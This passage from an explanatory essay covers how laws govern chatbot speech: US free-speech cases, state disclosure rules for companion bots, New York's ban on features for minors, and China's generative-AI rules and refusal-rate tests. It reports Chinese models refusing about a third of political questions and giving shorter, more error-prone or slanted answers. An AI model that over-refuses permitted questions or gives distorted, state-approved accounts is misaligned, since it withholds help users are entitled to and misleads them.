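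Later disputes have not settled the matter, and no appeals court appears to have decided whether a model's output is protected. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose ruled against several large technology companies in a case about online platforms. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a hostile account, says the ruling protects a platform's choice to block speech but not its choice to recommend it. If courts applied the same distinction to chatbots, a refusal might have more protection than an answer. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports another case in which a woman says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband.

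### Laws that make a chatbot say it is a chatbot

Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and all twelve require some notice that the user is talking to an AI system (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Nearly all exempt chatbots that a business uses for purposes such as customer service, so they would usually not cover a bank's assistant.

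New York nearly prescribed exact words. A bill from March 2025, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have required a notice, in bold capitals of at least 16-point type, that the companion was a computer program and "unable to feel human emotion". The enacted text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), requires only a clear statement, spoken or written, that the user is not communicating with a human. Dropping the sentence about emotion probably made the law easier to defend, because *Zauderer* covers only uncontroversial facts and philosophers dispute whether a machine could have feelings.

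California does not prescribe the wording either. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires a notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. It also requires a reminder for users the company knows are minors. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An earlier draft, which LegiPlex reproduces, would have required a notice to every user at the start and every three hours.

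| Law | Who gets a notice | How often |
|---|---|---|
| New York, in force since November 2025 | Every user | At the start, but no more than once a day, and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation |
| California, 2025 law | Anyone who could reasonably be misled | No interval set |
| California, 2025 law | Known minors | At least every three hours, with a reminder to take a break |
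| California, from July 2027 | Children | "Periodically" during extended conversations |

A reminder every three hours misses most of the ways people use a chatbot. In New York, a companion has to show the notice only once to someone who talks to it for 20 minutes at a time, six times a day. California is deleting its three-hour rule under a law that Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). From July 2027, the law requires notices in language that suits a child. It also limits a child to one hour per session by default, so a three-hour reminder would seldom have appeared anyway. If the deletion takes effect in January, as is usual for California statutes, children may have no guaranteed reminder until July.

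There is little evidence that the notices protect anyone. *CompanionSim* (2026), a study of how people react to humanlike chatbot behaviour, found that US participants liked chatbots less and had less cognitive trust in them (trust on factual and practical grounds) when the chatbots said they were not human. Lower trust is good if a user relies on a chatbot too much, but bad if the chatbot is urging her to call a crisis line. The study measured opinions of chatbots, not what happened to the people who used them.

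UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who argued that reminders may do nothing for people who knowingly choose a chatbot and may distress those who are already isolated. According to WUWM (2026), they also suggest that a reminder could lead people to reveal more, without the confidentiality they would have with a doctor. An experiment described in Dolan's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (2025) suggests the opposite, since participants revealed more when they believed the chatbot was a person. But that experiment varied how the chatbot was introduced, and did not test the effect of reminding a lonely user, three hours into a conversation, of something he already knew. A state could test this by having companies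 assign different wordings at random, which is possible only because the law leaves the wording open.

### From notices to forbidden opinions

New York went much further on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors. Some are plainly dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm, but the list also covers a chatbot's manner. A chatbot may not flatter a minor, suggest that it is a human character, or produce outputs framed as its "personal opinions". Each violation can cost up to $25,000.

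A chatbot that tells a 15-year-old "I think your second paragraph is stronger" might break the rule on opinions, and one that plays Abraham Lincoln for a history lesson might break the rule on human characters. The law exempts tools that only provide research or technical assistance, but a company would have to show that its chatbot can't discuss anything else. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected to an earlier version partly because it covered homework and language-learning tools. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), said that several categories in the final law are still broad or undefined.

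The law also affects adults, because a company may offer the listed features only to users whose age it has checked by an approved method. An adult who declines the check gets the version made for children.

If model output is protected speech, the ban on opinions will be much harder to defend than the notice, because the ban restricts what a chatbot may express instead of adding a fact. Opponents of chatbot rules rely on a 2011 Supreme Court decision that struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The federal government may join them. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on First Amendment grounds.

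### China's rules for generative AI

China regulates chatbot answers on almost every subject. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the political system, harms national security or the country's image, or promotes separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred. They also forbid obscenity and harmful falsehoods. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The measures do not apply to systems that a company or laboratory uses only internally.

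The officials who issued the measures wrote that their aims were to promote the healthy development of the technology and to protect national security, the public interest, and the rights of citizens and organisations. Regulators in any country could defend some of these aims. The rules also cover discrimination, privacy and trade secrets. The final version was milder than the April 2023 draft, which would have required generated content to be true and accurate.

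A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, turns these general duties into tests. It is formally voluntary, but companies use it to prepare for registration. It expects a company to have:

- *A keyword list* of at least 10,000 terms, covering political risks and discrimination.
- *A bank of at least 2,000 test questions.* In a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
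- *At least 500 questions the model should refuse.* It must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more.
- *At least 500 questions the model should answer.* It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300 or more. These include questions about China's political system, history and culture.

With samples of exactly 300 questions, a model may answer at most 15 that it should refuse and refuse at most 15 that it should answer. The designers evidently set the second limit to prevent over-refusal. A model that declined every question about Chinese history would fail, so it must discuss the subject acceptably.

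In China, the state leaves each company to compile its own answers and keyword list and to guess what officials will accept. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024, in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI*, that officials were testing models with their own questions. An employee of one company said its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that passing took months of guesswork. This uncertainty gives companies a reason to block more than the law requires.

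In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) repeatedly asked four Chinese and five American models 145 political questions. DeepSeek refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, they gave shorter answers with more factual errors. They also refused more often than the American models when asked in English, which makes it less likely that Chinese training text alone was the cause.

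Refusals are easier to count than distortions. One Chinese model in the study identified Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The error could be censorship or an ordinary hallucination, and the answer alone doesn't show which. A US government evaluation in September 2025 found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as American models did. The evaluators worked for a rival government and chose which narratives to count, though their result agrees with Pan and Xu's. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in both studies.

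### When approved answers become approved opinions

A hospital that tests its chatbot on 300 questions about Velotensin uses much the same technique as a Chinese company preparing to register a model. The lists, samples and pass marks can be used to catch criticism of the government as effectively as dosing errors. The objection that nobody should build such systems is based on this similarity.

A health ministry that must approve every answer the country's medical chatbots give can exclude criticism of itself without banning it. Suppose the ministry starts by approving answers about drug doses, and then a patient asks, "Why do I have to wait nine months for a new hip?" The ministry approves "Waiting times depend on demand and on how urgent each case is." That answer is true, but it omits that the ministry closed two surgical wards last year.

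Free-speech groups expect officials to use such a power if they get it. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed in Garcia's case, that without constitutional protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. A defender of that protection, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, gives the example of a rule that chatbots may recognise only two genders. The example is plausible, given that President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that met standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". That order applies only to government purchases, not to what companies may offer to everyone else.

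Leaving everything to the companies has its own dangers. A company can slant an answer, and users can't vote it out. Chatbots can also cause harm, and Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that courts should hold the companies responsible for it. But a company that is liable for harmful answers is still free to choose its words, so one can accept Bhardwaj's argument without having to support approval in advance.

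Defenders of approved language can offer four safeguards. One is to keep the subjects narrow. The FDA's control over drug labels has not extended to political opinion, partly because outsiders can use trial data to show that the agency is wrong about a dose. No trial can show that a model has harmed "the country's image". A reasonable limit would be to approve only statements that an independent expert could check against evidence. That would exclude the answer about waiting times, but it won't settle every case, since governments also fight over the evidence on vaccines and abortion pills.

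Publishing the catalogue would help with those problems. Anyone can read a drug label and complain about it, whereas Chinese companies keep their keyword lists private. The published version should include the topics that a chatbot must refuse, because readers can't easily notice what a list of answers omits. Some entries would have to stay secret, such as phrases that reveal how to get past a filter against bomb-making instructions, and officials may be tempted to keep embarrassing entries secret too.

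An appeal route lets critics act on the problems they find. When American states still licensed films, the Supreme Court ruled in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that the censor had to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove that the law did not protect it. A similar rule for chatbots would put the burden on the ministry instead of on whoever wanted the answer changed. Patients and doctors should also have the right to appeal. Amarin went to court because it had a drug to sell, but a company that wants the ministry to renew its licence may accept a misleading sentence about hospital waits.

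The remaining safeguard is the freedom to consult other sources, and the other safeguards partly depend on it. An American doctor who doubts a label can read the trials, ask a colleague and prescribe off-label. A patient in China has fewer ways to check a chatbot's answer, because the state also filters the internet and the press. A milder form of this problem could arise elsewhere if a government required every chatbot to give the same approved answers and most people stopped consulting other sources. A ministry that approves answers for its own hospitals' chatbot should therefore leave other chatbots free to report that the ministry closed the wards.
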